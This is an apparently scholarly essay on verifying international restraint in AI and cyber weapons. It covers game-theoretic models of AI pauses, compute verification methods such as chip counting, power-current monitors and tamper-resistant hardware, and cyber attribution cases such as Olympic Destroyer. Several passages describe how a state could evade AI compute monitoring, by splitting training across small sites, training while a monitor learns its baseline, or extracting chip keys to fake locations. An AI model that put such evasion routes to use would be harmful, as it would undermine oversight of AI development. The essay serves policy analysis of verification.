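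*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that pause AI development together, one of them six months behind the other. In the main example, the follower would need twelve months of secret work to reach the paused leader, so the leader has twelve months to notice and restart. Monitoring that catches 32% of secret programmes in that time is enough to remove the incentive to cheat. This is far lower than the nine in ten that failed above, but the two figures aren't directly comparable, because Gan counts only findings that come in time to act on, the prize for a successful breach is small (3.2, against 2.5 for cooperation), and the model has no false alarms. A follower that cheated anyway, perhaps because it misjudged its chances, would still succeed about two times in three.

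In Gan's model, the window shrinks even while both countries comply, because they go on installing chips during the pause and a secret programme that starts later moves faster. After one year the leader has 8.6 months to respond, and after two years it has 5.7. If a secret programme takes ten months to discover, the leader would find it in time if it began at the start of the pause, but too late if it began a year later. Shorter windows require more monitoring, and from about month 19 the monitoring costs more than either country gains from the agreement. Gan chose the payoffs and costs for illustration, and the month in which the agreement fails depends heavily on them. At half the monitoring cost the agreement lasts to about month 32, and at double the cost it never starts.

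The gap between the rivals also matters. If the follower has as much compute as the leader, the initial window is 4.4 months instead of twelve. Between exact equals, any secret progress puts the cheater ahead at once, and the size of lead needed to be decisive then becomes the important question. In the small model, *w* rises slowly during a pause even though nobody has cheated and inspections remain as effective as before.

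How quickly each side learns what the other has done affects whether restraint starts, as well as whether it lasts. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that may stop developing a dangerous technology but learn only after a delay that the other has stopped. If the delay is too long, neither can count on the other to follow, and an endless race becomes self-enforcing. But when each firm is also unsure whether its rival is rational enough to stop at all, a shorter delay can tempt each to wait for the other to stop first. Shortening the delay further removes that temptation.

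### Whether AI would bring a decisive lead

Everything in the last two subsections depends on *w* and *W*, and people disagree sharply about both.

Those who expect a decisive lead in AI argue that a small head start can grow if better models speed up the work on their successors. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) collects statements of this view, including one by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. He wrote that a lead of mere months could be decisive if progress became very fast, because months might separate roughly human-level systems from far superior ones. In the paper's reconstruction of the argument, the leader uses the superior systems to design new weapons and perhaps to launch cyberattacks that disable a rival's means of retaliation. Aschenbrenner thinks the advantage would hold even against nuclear deterrents.

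AI companies have made similar arguments. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has suggested that a temporary lead could be turned into a lasting one. Anthropic's *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* argues that democracies already have a substantial lead in compute and that their main task is to avoid wasting it. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and would benefit from policies that slow them down, so its confidence that the lead can last deserves somewhat less weight.

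Sceptics answer that leads in AI have so far been hard to keep. According to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), the United States had about ten times as much AI computing infrastructure as China, and $109 billion of private AI investment in 2024 against China's $9.3 billion, yet no lasting gap in capabilities followed. Methods spread, and efficiency gains let the follower achieve more with fewer resources. Similarly, in Gan's model, the follower initially gets 81% of its progress from ideas that diffuse from the leader. This also gives a leader that pauses some safety, because the follower runs out of ideas to borrow as it draws level.

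Others doubt that even a real lead would be decisive. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that very advanced AI might overwhelm a rival that had only today's systems, but not one slightly behind. Military strength may still depend mostly on large numbers of weapons such as drones. A country that saw itself losing could also sabotage the leader's data centres or attack them with missiles, and nobody can reliably prevent either at present. Patell and Guest add that a decisive lead would have to make the harm from nuclear retaliation tolerable, which requires many demanding technical conditions to hold at once.

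The sceptics have the better evidence, since their opponents mostly rely on a conjecture about what happens once AI systems do most of the research. But the sceptics' record of vanishing leads comes largely from years when people did the research, so it cannot rule out the conjecture.

An agreement's stability may not depend much on who is right about the chance of a decisive lead. The *w* and *W* in the formula are the beliefs of a government that is thinking about cheating, and a rival will also judge the danger by what it thinks that government believes. With *W* = 50 and *D* = 0.9, restraint fails as soon as the government puts its chance of winning above about 14%, even if the breach brings no other gain. Even someone who thinks a decisive lead unlikely could easily put the chance that high. Patell and Guest similarly observe that a state that believes its rival is close to a decisive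 lead may strike first out of fear, whether or not such a lead is possible.

### What the model leaves out

Real agreements often have more than two parties. Daley also considers only the United States and China, but notes that a working system would need the cooperation of other states that host chips and cloud services. Extra parties need not be a problem if everyone sees everything. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh find that their result for perfectly visible stopping extends to any number of firms, because each firm that stops knows that all the others will see it. When errors are possible, however, each extra member adds another chance of a false suspicion. If each of ten members is falsely suspected in 2% of rounds, and any such suspicion ends the agreement, it collapses by mistake in 18% of rounds, and the multiplier falls from 7.47 to 2.78.

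Permanent collapse is also an unusually harsh punishment. Green and Porter replaced the permanent punishment in James Friedman's earlier work (1971) with price wars of fixed length. *Optimal cartel equilibria with imperfect monitoring* (Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti, 1986) later showed that some of the best arrangements in Green and Porter's setting use only two production levels. States, like the firms in these models, could suspend an agreement and then resume it.

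Suspending restraint for five rounds, rather than permanently, raises its value from 8.5 to 9.3 because a false alarm does less harm. But the largest temptation the threat can deter falls from 7.47·*D* to about 3.36·*D*. The suspension easily deters a temptation of 1 when all three probabilities are 0.95, but when *D* is 0.15, only the threat of permanent collapse does. So the states with the poorest evidence most need the harshest threat, and they are also the most likely to carry it out against someone innocent.

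The victim must also be willing to punish a breach. The small model assumes this, but ending restraint hurts the victim too. Gan considers a scenario in which a renewed race carries an 80% risk of catastrophe, against 2.3% for a completed pause. A leader that discovered a breach early in that pause would rather keep waiting than restart the race, so its threat to restart isn't believable. The threat becomes believable only after about six months of safety research, when a race is survivable enough.

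Finally, the model assumes that both states want mutual restraint. If *c* is zero or negative, so is *V*, and no amount of detection will make a state give up a breach that benefits it. Game theorists call a game Deadlock when each side prefers mutual defection to mutual restraint. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) used such a game. In a single round, two players earned 2 each if both developed AI unsafely and 1 each if both played safe. But the risk of disaster built up over the whole race. Each player earned 59 in total if both always played safe, and 68 multiplied by the chance of avoiding disaster if both always played unsafe. Mutual safety therefore became the better outcome once the risk of disaster passed about 13%.

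Whether two governments are in a prisoner's dilemma or in Deadlock can therefore depend on how dangerous they think the race is. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh likewise find that no agreement to hold back is stable when the risk is low, however quickly each firm sees what the other is doing. Monitoring can also reduce *c*, since inspectors may learn military secrets. And as Daley points out, a state that expects its lead to last has little reason to accept monitoring. Better verification cannot give such a state an interest in restraint.

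## Observability: seeing that a rule was broken

Even if two states both want restraint, each has to notice when the other violates it, and in cyberspace that can take years. Russian intelligence had broken into the American software company SolarWinds by September 2019. From March 2020 the intruders hid a back door in updates for one of its network management programs, and about 18,000 customers installed an infected update. The intruders spied on a much smaller number, including nine US federal agencies and about a hundred companies. The campaign came to light only in December 2020, at least fifteen months after the intruders first got into SolarWinds. The security firm FireEye discovered it while investigating a breach of its own network. FireEye's staff had noticed that someone had registered a second phone to an employee's account.

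Volt Typhoon, the Chinese group inside American infrastructure networks, stayed hidden for longer. In February 2024 the American cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI, the National Security Agency and allied services reported that the group had kept access to some victims' networks for at least five years. The victims ran communications, energy, transport and water systems. The hackers mostly used stolen passwords and the administration tools already on the machines, so their activity looked like routine maintenance.

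SolarWinds was espionage, which the UN norms do not cover, so it is evidence about detection but provides little evidence about compliance. Someone eventually noticed in both cases, but a response five years late deters very little.

### Why cyber capabilities stay hidden

An exploit is code or a technique that takes advantage of a software flaw. A state can display a missile without losing it, but an exploit loses much of its value once others have seen it, because the software's maker can repair the flaw. The National Security Agency kept an exploit called EternalBlue secret for years. Microsoft issued a repair in March 2017, and a month later a group that had obtained the code published it. North Korean hackers used it in May and Russia built it into NotPetya in June, against computers whose owners had not yet installed the repair. An exploit can therefore still work after it is exposed,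 but the agency had lost the secret and could not stop others from using it.

EternalBlue also shows how small and easy to copy these tools are. Inspectors can confirm that a bomber has been destroyed by watching a crew cut it up, but a state that promised to give up its exploits could delete them in front of witnesses and keep copies on a memory stick.

Because spying and pre-positioning look so alike, a defender who catches an intrusion may still learn little about its purpose. The American agencies concluded that Volt Typhoon was preparing for disruption partly because its targets, such as water companies, hold little that a spy would want. That reasoning would not work for an intrusion into a defence ministry, which holds much that a spy would want.

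### Monitoring that reassures and monitoring that exposes

A state that keeps its promises could invite its rival to inspect, so secrecy alone doesn't explain why states make so few arms control agreements. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) models one state that may arm in secret and another that may monitor it. The chance of catching secret arming must be high enough to deter cheating, and it must be higher if the weapons could be built quickly or would shift the balance of power a lot. But inspectors may also learn where a base is weak or what else it holds. If they learn too much, their government will gain more by attacking or arming than by keeping the deal. Expecting this, the inspected state keeps them out. A deal is possible only if monitoring can reveal enough to deter cheating without revealing so much that the other side gains by breaking the deal.

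Coe and Vaynman's clearest case is Iraq, which had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing the most intrusive inspections. They attribute this to Saddam Hussein's fear that the United States would use what inspectors learned to help overthrow him. The obstruction left other governments unconvinced that the programmes had stopped and contributed to the 2003 war.

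Coe and Vaynman find that if inspections reveal nothing of military value, some deal is always possible, however great the temptation. This seems to contradict the worked model of two states, in which a large enough prize broke restraint even under perfect monitoring. Unlike the worked model, theirs assumes that a rival who sees everything reacts as fast as it would have without a deal, so a cheater gains no head start. It also lets the watching state offer concessions in other disputes in return for compliance. A secret training run that finished before anyone could react would be closer to the worked model.

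Checking that a state has kept to limits on cyber weapons takes intrusive inspection, and states can accept little of it without harming their own security. Coe and Vaynman say that warships should be easier to limit than cyber weapons of similar impact, because a warship is large and looks nothing like a merchant vessel. States may be able to accept even less inspection of cyber weapons than Coe and Vaynman's argument implies. An inspector at a missile base might learn secrets that happen to be near the missiles, but an inspector who reads an exploit learns how the weapon works, and can then fix the flaw in their own country's systems or copy the tool.

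In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) examine which technologies make this problem worst. They sort 24 weapon technologies by how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian use, and by how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use them. Widespread use matters because an inspector then sees more that is unrelated to the agreement.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
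| Military use easy to recognise | Long-range missiles since 1970: several treaties | Warships and aircraft: limits checked by spying or by restricted inspections |
| Military use hard to recognise | Nuclear technology: intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, drones, modern biotechnology and satellites: almost no agreements |

Military and civilian rockets became easier to tell apart over time. In the mid-1960s American officials could not reliably distinguish Soviet space launchers from missiles. They demanded inspections of both, and talks on a freeze failed. By the early 1970s the Soviet Union kept its missiles in silos and launched spacecraft from well-known sites, so the United States dropped the demand and the two sides agreed on limits. Military and civilian uses of satellite technology became harder to tell apart, because a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could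 also wreck it, and three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons then failed.

The one major treaty in the worst group, the Biological Weapons Convention, has no inspectors. The United States rejected a proposed way of verifying compliance because of concerns about proprietary information (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024, *Governing dual-use technologies*). It took defectors to expose the Soviet Union's secret biological weapons programme.

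Vaynman and Volpe graded the technologies knowing which ones had produced agreements, so the fit may make their theory look slightly stronger than it is. They also accept that politics matters alongside technology. Still, they expect attempts to control military AI to face insurmountable obstacles, because any sign that a system is military would be buried in its code, and because AI will be part of so many other systems that revealing one could expose the rest.

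Only the second half of that argument applies to a cap on training runs. The data centres that train frontier models also serve customers and may do work for governments, so inspectors could see much more than the training runs. The first half does not apply because a cap would bind military and civilian developers alike, and a verifier would need to know how large a run was but not what it was for.

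### Chips, power and buildings

Training a frontier model takes chips, electricity and buildings, which outsiders can in principle count or measure. Some laws use 10^26 operations as a threshold. If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second and a run of that size lasts 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds), one chip completes about 3.1 × 10^21 operations, so the run needs about 32,000 chips. At 1.4 kilowatts each, they draw 45 megawatts, roughly as much as 35,000 to 40,000 American homes.

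These numbers shrink as training methods improve. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimated that AI algorithms become about six times more efficient each year. At that rate, a developer could reach the same capability each year with a sixth of the computation it needed the year before. Spreading the training run over a year would let the developer use even fewer chips.

| Same capability, reached | Chips for a 90-day run | Power | Chips for a one-year run | Power |
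|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 32,000 | 45 MW | 7,900 | 11 MW |
| After one year | 5,400 | 7.5 MW | 1,300 | 1.9 MW |
| After two years | 900 | 1.3 MW | 220 | 0.3 MW |

This matters less than it seems in an open race, because a developer who wants to lead needs more than today's capability, and the largest training runs stay large. It matters a great deal under an agreement that freezes the frontier, because the level a cheater has to beat stays fixed while the number of chips needed to reach it keeps falling.

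Large AI data centres are easy to find. The research group Epoch AI estimates their size from satellite images, building permits and company statements. The cooling equipment around a building, for example, roughly indicates how much power the machines inside can use. *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity* (September 2026) estimates that the computers at the largest operating site, Colossus 2 in Tennessee, can use 946 megawatts. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026) estimates that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest, has about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2. A private group can therefore estimate the size of some of the biggest AI facilities in the United States and China, but nobody outside government can do the same for either country's hacking units.

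Such estimates reveal little about what the computers are doing. By the figures above, Colossus 2 could perform 10^26 operations in a little over four days, and the site in Inner Mongolia could do so in about two months. A satellite image can show that the owner had the capacity to train a model with that much computation, but not whether it did.

Governments have other ways to look for violations without asking permission. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists infrared images, electricity data, customs records, financial intelligence and whistleblowers. It also describes ways a determined state might evade detection, such as building underground, masking its power use or making its own chips. Electricity readings may reveal only large violations. These methods therefore work best for detecting big new sites, and work badly for detecting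 small ones or forbidden work at known sites.

### How a verifier could check

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) divide verification into two tasks. A verifier has to confirm that owners have accurately declared how they use their AI chips, and that nobody is using chips in undeclared ways, in either known or hidden data centres.

Chip accounting deals with the second task. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) favour tracking chips over searching for secret buildings, because the supply chain for advanced chips is narrow. Inspectors would count the chips in each declared data centre and install cameras to check that none are removed. Alternatively, servers in known places could estimate roughly where a chip is by timing its reply to a message. Since no signal travels faster than light,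 a quick reply means that the chip is nearby. The chip would sign its reply with a secret key, but anyone who extracted the key could fake the location.

A chip count can reveal missing hardware, but it can't show what the remaining chips compute. A rival also learns from it where the data centres are and how much computing a country could mobilise. States have accepted similar disclosures before. Nearly all of them declared the locations of their nuclear energy facilities, as Baker (2023) notes in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, and the two superpowers told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. Counting by hand could start as soon as governments allowed it, but checking locations remotely would probably require chips that are harder to tamper with. Both methods miss chips that smugglers moved before the counting began.

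Workload records show what the counted chips are used for. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, proposes that AI companies regularly report how much compute goes into AI research, safety research and serving customers, and that outside auditors check the reports. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, describe how this could work. Each company would log every job's chip-hours, user, model and data, and publish totals. In their example, a company that agrees to slow down cuts the share of compute for capabilities research from 66% to 20%. They concede that the basic version would not withstand the pressure to cheat in a real slowdown, but they think additional audits could limit the error to about 6%.

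Whether a 6% error is acceptable depends on the rule. It's small for an agreement that aims to cut capabilities research by two thirds, but it could be far too much for a ban on large training runs. Six per cent of the chips at a site like Colossus 2 would be about 40,000, enough to complete the 10^26 run in less than 90 days.

Auditors can test the records by repeating part of a declared job and comparing the results. The company would have to let someone else run its code, so the test has to happen in a data centre that both sides trust to keep secrets. Scher and Thiergart say that would be hard to achieve.

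Chips can also be measured from outside. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clipped a current sensor to the power supply of an AI chip and recorded 23.4 hours of idling, training and inference (the everyday use of a finished model). Kimpson trained a program on idling and inference to flag anything that looked different, so it needed no examples of cheating. The program flagged at least 99.9% of the stretches of training, even with five kinds of disguise. When the operator switched between training and permitted work, it caught all 188 episodes, usually within about three seconds.

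The test also showed that if the operator secretly trains a model while the program is learning what normal work looks like, the monitor can miss later training and give no sign that anything is wrong. This is a serious weakness. Kimpson's monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. One alarm is too few to estimate a rate reliably, but monitors that erred this often on 32,000 chips would raise more than 3,600 false alarms an hour. A working system would therefore have to combine many readings before anyone made an accusation. The sensor never reads the model or its data, so it reveals much less than an audit, though it does record when a laboratory is busy.

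This monitor treats all training as forbidden, which suits a complete pause. *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification* (Lui, 2026) warns against putting most of the effort into checks of this kind. If an agreement allowed training up to some limit, the verifier would have to establish how large a run was, which is probably harder. Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors could make this measurement less important by restricting how much data flows in and out of small groups of chips, say 128 at a time. The text a model produces for users would still fit through the connection, but the much larger amounts of data that chips exchange in a big training run would not. This would take only minor changes to existing technology and no access to anyone's code, although inspectors would need to visit the chips.

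Inspections can substitute for much of the missing technology. An inspector with broad access can count chips, read logs, question engineers and review code. The nuclear record is mostly encouraging. Baker found no known major failure in the strongest verification systems, but an earlier system that concentrated on declared facilities repeatedly missed undeclared ones, and Iraq nearly developed nuclear weapons despite inspections. Interviews and protection for whistleblowers could help find hidden sites, since a large secret project needs many people. Baker and colleagues consider these methods relatively simple, but their success would depend on how many people know the secret and how loyal those people are. Inspections are also the method most likely to expose other secrets, because inspectors in a data centre see more than they came to check.

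The most ambitious proposal would build the check into the hardware. A second processor would sit beside each AI chip in a sealed case. It could save snapshots of the chip's memory, compare them with the job the owner declared, and report whether the two match without revealing the model or the data. This could catch almost any false declaration. If someone opened the case, the chip would stop working.

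Each state would have to trust the device's maker, who could use a hidden flaw to cheat or even to switch off a rival's chips. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* recalls the suspicion that the National Security Agency deliberately weakened an American encryption standard, and suggests safeguards. Each device could contain two checking processors, one from each bloc, and lock itself if their results differed. Or each bloc could build the sealed cases for the other's chips, since it would want those cases to be impossible to open.

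The same report proposes closely examining one in every thousand finished devices. If a cheater slipped 1,000 doctored devices into production, the sample would have a 63% chance of including at least one. By the same formula, the chance would be nearly 100% for 5,400 doctored devices but only 59% for 900. Better training methods would therefore weaken this safeguard too, although it is only one of several in the proposal.

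Most of this technology is unfinished. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart thought that engineers could design and test one version of the sealed device in less than two years and fit it to existing chips. A year later Baker and colleagues still expected that, without substantial further research, cheaters could get around the hardware methods. The field is small but growing. Perrigo (2026), in *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race*, describes a small group of engineers working on such tools, and a workshop in May 2026 drew more than a hundred researchers. David (in Somerville) (2026), who disclaims expertise, points out in the survey *Recent work on AI workload verification* that if a treaty were signed now, a pause on training would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites, and that better tools would let the data centres reopen.

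### What monitoring would miss

All these proposals work best when a developer trains a model in a few large places. Developers have good reasons to do so without an agreement, but an agreement would give a cheater a reason to spread the work over many smaller sites. Scher and Thiergart expect that several groups of about 5,000 chips could together carry out a large training run, and conclude that inspectors might have to monitor even fairly small data centres. Inspectors would then have many more sites to visit, which would raise the cost and put more secrets at risk. By the arithmetic above, 5,000 chips is also close to what a single developer would need after one year of progress.

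Developers can also improve a model after its training run has ended, either by training it further on particular tasks, which takes less computation, or by letting it reason for longer before it answers. Daley notes that longer reasoning can add new capabilities without a new training run. A verifier who watched only for large training runs would see nothing unusual, because the extra computation looks like ordinary use. An agreement could cover use as well, but inspectors would then have to examine the part of the business that holds customers' data.

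Outsiders learn about most models when companies release them, but a company can choose not to release a model. In early 2026 Anthropic withheld its latest Mythos model from the public, according to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), the research organisation FAR.AI's account of the May workshop. Anthropic announced that decision itself. A government that trained a model for its own use would have no reason to tell anyone, and it could run the model in secret on far fewer chips than it needed for training.

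Training records would show that a large run took place, but only tests of the finished model would show what it can do. Scher and Thiergart describe how a rival could test a model without being able to steal it, inside a protected part of a chip that runs only code both sides have approved. The rival would still need proof that the tested model is the one in use, and tests that reliably reveal dangerous abilities. Developing such tests is a scientific problem that better hardware can't solve.

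A finished model, like an exploit, is a file that people can copy, so destroying one copy does little to prove that no others exist. The two differ mainly in how they are made. Training a frontier model takes thousands of chips weeks or months, while an exploit may take one person with a laptop. Violations are therefore much easier to observe in AI than in cyberspace before a training run is complete, but perhaps no easier afterwards.

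### When better monitoring makes agreement harder

In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit suspicious sites, where they could also spy. The treaty signed later that year did not ban underground tests. Daley uses the episode to argue that each side's number was a political judgement about how much doubt it could accept, which no technical expert could have supplied.

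Daley thinks the problem could be worse for AI, because efforts to protect secrets can conflict with efforts to verify compliance. Even a record of when chips are busy might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, particularly if a rival combines it with satellite images and job advertisements. A state that worries about such inferences shares less monitoring data. Its rival is then less sure that it is complying, and opponents of the agreement in the rival state use the doubt to demand stricter proof. Stricter proof requires more access, which makes the first state more worried about spying. AI speeds up this cycle, since programs that are better at spotting a forbidden run are also better at drawing other conclusions from the same data. States must also consider what future systems might extract from data that a rival has stored.

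In Coe and Vaynman's model, better analysis makes a deal easier because a verifier can detect more with the same access. It also reduces how much access a state can safely allow, because the same access now gives away more. Daley is right that the second effect could outweigh the first, but he has no complete example of better monitoring wrecking an agreement. The history of missile limits suggests the opposite. Coe and Vaynman credit better monitoring from outside for the first agreement to limit long-range missiles, while Vaynman and Volpe think it mattered more that missiles had become easier to recognise. Either way, the United States could check what it needed to without sending anyone onto a Soviet base. It is unclear whether AI sensors can provide as clear a view with as little intrusion.

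Daley's main reply is to build what he calls filterability into the verification system. Inspectors would use tools that pass on only the answer to the agreed question, rather than promise to ignore whatever else they see. The inspected state could check what the tools had collected, kept and disclosed. Researchers have measured and reduced leaks of other information in six narrow verification tasks, but nobody has shown that the approach would work against a government's intelligence services. It also can't prevent those services from combining the answers with what they learn elsewhere.

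Negotiators can restrict when and where inspectors look. The 1987 treaty that abolished intermediate-range missiles allowed highly intrusive visits for a fixed period, after which each side relied on its own intelligence. That worked for weapons the parties were destroying for good. Inspections for a fixed period would suit a limit on AI training less well, because it would need checks for as long as it lasted.

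A less demanding agreement might need less proof. Daley's own example only requires governments to declare large training runs in advance and have them monitored, so that neither side is taken by surprise. Vaynman and Volpe suggest regulating how states use technologies such as AI rather than whether they possess them, as the cyber norms mostly do. Other states could then judge an act by its effects, without inspecting computers. But they could respond only after the damage was done, which would be too late if a secret programme had already produced a decisive lead.

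Designers can also settle some disputes about evidence before they become political. Opponents of the nuclear test ban argued that a cheater could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. The effect was real, but each side estimated its strength using assumptions chosen to suit its case. To avoid a repeat, Daley wants independent teams to try to defeat AI monitoring under conditions agreed in advance, and a panel trusted by both sides to handle the sensitive results. Baker adds that all the strongest nuclear verification systems grew out of weaker ones, so even an incomplete system for AI could be worth starting early.

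Chinese and Western researchers have begun some joint work on verification. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, November 2026) considers how the two countries could develop tools that both would trust. For the nuclear test ban, an international group of scientists spent two decades developing and testing methods that later became part of the treaty. There is less time to do this for AI. If training efficiency keeps improving sixfold a year, a training run that now takes 32,000 chips will need about 150 in three years.

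## Attribution: establishing who broke the rule

In 1998, while the United States was preparing for possible military action against Iraq, intruders copied sensitive data from American military networks. Investigators blamed Iraq. The attacks came from Abu Dhabi, and the Department of Defense even sent a strike team there. The culprits were three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) gives the case as an example of misidentification.

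The investigators had traced the machines correctly, but they were wrong about the people using them and therefore about the state. People often treat these as a single question when they argue about attribution. To hold a government responsible for a cyber operation, a victim needs separate evidence to establish which machines the attack came from, who was operating them, and whether the law treats those people's acts as the acts of a state.

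The machines used in an attack are usually the easiest to trace, but tracing them reveals little about who was responsible, because hackers rent servers abroad or take over someone else's. To identify the people, analysts compare the attack with earlier ones. According to Talos, the security research group of the network company Cisco, they compare the servers, the malicious code and other traces, the choice of victims, and the hackers' working methods. Methods are harder to fake than code, which anyone can borrow, because an impostor has to know how another group works and then work the same way.

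The best evidence often comes from spying. An intelligence service that has broken into the hackers' own network, or has a source in their office, may be able to identify them directly. But publishing an intercepted message shows the hackers which channel to close, and may endanger a human source. Talos therefore expects organisations with such evidence to be the least likely to share it. The UK government says they have no general legal duty to do so, and treats the decision to name a culprit as a matter of policy. The UN experts recommend, but do not require, that accusers substantiate their claims.

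### Olympic Destroyer

On 9 February 2018, during the opening ceremony of the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea, the wireless network for reporters failed and the Games' website went down. Many people could not print their tickets, and their seats stayed empty. The cause was a data-erasing program that researchers named Olympic Destroyer.

The program's code contained clues pointing to several possible culprits. The program looked for a file whose name resembled those in an attack on a bank in Bangladesh by hackers linked to Lazarus, a North Korean group. It also erased only the first 4,096 bytes of large files, as one of those hackers' programs did. The security firm Intezer Labs found that 18.5% of the code matched one Chinese group's password-stealing tool, and that another function had previously appeared only in a second Chinese group's software. Talos examined these clues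 later that month and found most of them weak. Anyone could have copied the file names and the erasing method from published reports, and the Chinese password tool was based on Mimikatz, a program that anyone can download. Talos concluded that the available evidence was not enough to identify the attacker.

A stronger clue pointed to North Korea. Microsoft's programming tools leave a hidden record in each program, called a Rich header, that lists the tools used to build it. The header in Olympic Destroyer's erasing component was identical to one in a Lazarus program, which suggested that the same people had built both on the same system. But analysts at the Russian security company Kaspersky reported on its research blog, Securelist, that someone had copied the header from the Lazarus program. The header listed a Microsoft toolkit from the late 1990s, but the erasing component referred to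 a Windows component that did not exist then and began with start-up code that only the 2010 toolkit produces. The analysts also found a second version of the eraser, which the attackers had apparently built in a hurry less than two hours after hitting hotels in Pyeongchang. Its header was genuine, probably because they forgot to forge it.

Kaspersky has given two accounts of how nearly the trick worked. Its analysts wrote on Securelist that the match had felt like a false flag from the beginning. According to Kaspersky's *The Olympic False Flag*, the match first led them to conclude provisionally that Lazarus was responsible, and they looked again only because other details did not fit.

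Exposing the forgery removed the best evidence against North Korea but did not identify the forger. By mid-2018, Kaspersky's analysts saw a resemblance to the methods of Sofacy, a group that Western governments say is part of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency. The analysts wrote on Securelist that they had only low to moderate confidence in this view.

American intelligence had an answer much sooner. About two weeks after the ceremony, two unnamed US officials told the Washington Post that the GRU had hacked the Games and used North Korean internet addresses to shift the blame. One of them called it "essentially a Korean problem". The office of the Director of National Intelligence declined to comment, and the organisers in Pyeongchang would not confirm whether Russia was responsible (Press Herald, 2018). In *Russians Hacked the Olympics*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2018)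 was not convinced about the motive and pointed out that the evidence was secret, so nobody outside the government could verify the claim.

Britain and the United States publicly blamed the GRU on 19 October 2020, more than 32 months after the attack. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged in Connection with Worldwide Deployment* (2020) lists what each of six officers allegedly did. Yuriy Andrienko and Petr Pliskin, for example, are accused of writing parts of Olympic Destroyer. The department thanked South Korea, Georgia, New Zealand, Britain's intelligence services, Google, Cisco, Facebook and Twitter for their help. The lead prosecutor in Pittsburgh said the work had taken more than two years, so some of the delay probably went into building a criminal case. The charges are accusations, and a court may never test the evidence because all six men lived in Russia.

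### The legal test and how proxies exploit it

The indictment made the legal question simple because GRU officers are state officials, and a state is responsible for what its officials do. Hackers outside the government are harder to connect to the state. Under Article 8 of the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility, their conduct counts as the state's only if they were in fact acting on its instructions or under its direction or control. The legal scholar Mačák reads instructions, direction and control as three separate tests, any one of which is enough.

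Courts have disagreed about how much control a state must have over a group for the group's operations to be attributed to it. CCDCOE sets out the two standards. The International Court of Justice requires "effective control", which means that the state could control how the particular operation began, was carried out and ended. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted "overall control", which means that the state gave the group support such as money, training or equipment, and took part in organising or planning its operations. Brazil, the Netherlands and Norway have adopted the stricter standard, effective control, for cyber operations.

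The choice of standard can decide a case. In the 1980s the United States supported rebels in Nicaragua and helped them choose targets, but the International Court of Justice did not attribute the rebels' acts to the United States. It might have done so under the looser standard. According to Opinio Juris' *Error 404 Responsibility Not Found*, no claimant has satisfied the effective control test before that court.

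A government can exploit this by paying hackers, protecting them from the police and letting them know which countries it dislikes, without ordering any particular attack. The victim may then know who the hackers are and which government they please, but still be unable to hold the state responsible. *Projecting Power* (2020) describes a company that hacked for North Korea while also selling ordinary programming to paying customers. A manager supervised the staff, and a separate political attaché watched them. The state controlled the company closely, but an outsider would have needed evidence from inside the company to show it. Chatham House (2026) finds that the high threshold of control often makes it difficult to attribute the acts of cyber proxies to a state.

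The Norwegian government's *Norwegian Positions on Selected Questions of International Law Relating to Cyberspace* (2021) treats this as a problem of evidence and says the law is clear. It also offers due diligence as a fallback. Norm 13(c) expects states to act against harmful operations from their own territory, and due diligence treats that expectation as a legal duty. The duty extends to operations that a state should have known about, and the victim does not have to prove that the state ordered them. But the fallback only helps against governments that accept it. Britain considers due diligence a voluntary norm that has not yet become binding law for cyberspace, as does Israel in a position published on the Cyber Policy Portal.

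A state can also become responsible for an operation by acknowledging it and adopting it as its own. One government would infer this from approval or even acquiescence, according to its legal position in a United Nations database. A state that uses proxies to avoid blame is unlikely to endorse their operations openly.

### From knowing to accusing

Investigators have become better at identifying state hackers. Mandiant's *APT44* (2024) draws on more than a decade of tracking Sandworm, the GRU's Unit 74455, and uses published pictures of the unit's anniversary badge to date the unit's founding to 2009. Israel's position is that attribution is becoming more of a theoretical problem, because states have become better at it and weaker states can rely on information from other governments and companies.

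Governments have also become quicker to accuse. The UK government's *UK exposes series of Russian cyber attacks against Olympic and Paralympic Games* (2020) gives the dates of this unit's operations and of the British accusations that followed.

| Operation | Date | Britain named the GRU | Approximate delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Ukrainian blackout | December 2015 | February 2020 | 50 months |
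| Second Ukrainian blackout | December 2016 | February 2020 | 38 months |
| NotPetya | June 2017 | February 2018 | 8 months |
| BadRabbit, a ransomware attack | October 2017 | October 2018 | 12 months |
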